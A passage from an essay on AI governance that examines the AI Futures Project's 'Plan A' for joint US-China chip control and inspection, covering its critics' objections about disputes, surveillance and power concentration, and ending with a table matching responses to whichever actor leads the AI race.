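Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the mechanism. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the most brilliant humans and put those systems to work on alignment,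 under heavy guard.

The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan doesn't last longer partly for that reason, and partly because arms treaties tend to collapse eventually and better algorithms will make secret projects harder to find.

Neither government would have to trust the other's promises, which is the plan's great strength when both doubt whoever is ahead. But the plan still assumes a good leader at the start. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that in the scenario the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests. The United States also gives up a large lead, which an American government that wanted to dominate the world would have no reason to do.

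The AI Futures Project wants to keep companies in several countries at the frontier and let the public see how they train their systems, so that the deal doesn't concentrate power. It would also limit how far companies' internal models can surpass the ones everyone else can use.

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents yell and threaten each other until they agree. They argue under the threat of mutual destruction, because each country could wreck the other's computing power but would lose its own. The reviewer points out that nothing signals dangerous AI as clearly as radar signals a nuclear launch. One country might also use the threat for other purposes, especially if its economy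 depended less on AI chips than the other's.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better idea. The author thinks the plan is a big improvement on the present even if governments have to improvise a solution to each dispute. That is probably true once the deal exists, but the reviewer is right that governments might not sign without knowing how disputes would end.

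Enforcing Plan A could concentrate power too. The equipment for inspecting data centres would let governments read almost everything people asked an AI. The plan guarantees that companies won't store users' conversations, but only for computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It allows the equivalent of 100 billion chips without that protection, so the guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. A commenter added that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that leaves power with the people carrying it out, and that they will prefer that one. For example, Washington and Beijing could agree to all of Plan A except its privacy protections.

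The author answered that this is a problem for the other plans too, that surveillance would probably be worse with fewer companies and countries at the frontier, and that Plan A could work with much more private use. But mutual inspection only protects each government from the other. It gives neither a reason to protect its own citizens or people in other countries, such as Malaysia. If both governments wanted to read people's conversations, they could cheat together, and only courts, legislatures and other countries could object.

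Public research makes it harder for a leader to hide what it has, but it could also spread an algorithm that makes a dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. One commenter on the plan's announcement wanted strict limits on publication for this reason. Another replied that if inspectors shared such an algorithm with both governments, each could secretly run it on hidden chips. The AI Futures Project also describes a much longer pause, called Plan S, which one author says might be even better than Plan A. A longer pause gives alignment research more time but relies on enforcement for longer, so it appeals more to people who fear AI takeover than to those who fear the enforcers.

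China might also see no need for a deal. The reviewer put the American lead at about eight months and noted that China is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. The author agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but expected that the United States would then have more.

### Matching the choice to the leader

None of these responses suits every leader. The table gives the main condition for choosing each one. Narrowing a lead includes both making the leader share its technology and helping others catch up.

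| Who is ahead | Widen the lead if | Narrow the lead if | Slow everyone if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful company that others can hold to its promises | It needs more time for safety work, and the help stops if its conduct gets worse | It is becoming too powerful for its board and regulators to stop | Careless rivals have to slow down too |
| A reckless company | A regulator can make it spend the extra months on safety | The next company is clearly more careful | The rules cover every company near the frontier, and outsiders can check |
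| An authoritarian state | The likely alternative is an AI takeover or rule by fanatics | It is close to dominating other countries, and they can catch up without starting a war | It fears losing control of AI more than it wants to dominate, and inspectors can check |
| An ideological faction | Almost every other likely outcome is even worse | A closer race is less dangerous than the faction's victory | Inspections work without trust, and others can use the time to remove it from power |
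| A leader that outsiders can't judge, or that may soon change | The help goes only to developers that meet public conditions | Nobody else could check its systems if it got further ahead | Governments use the time to build checks that would bind any leader |
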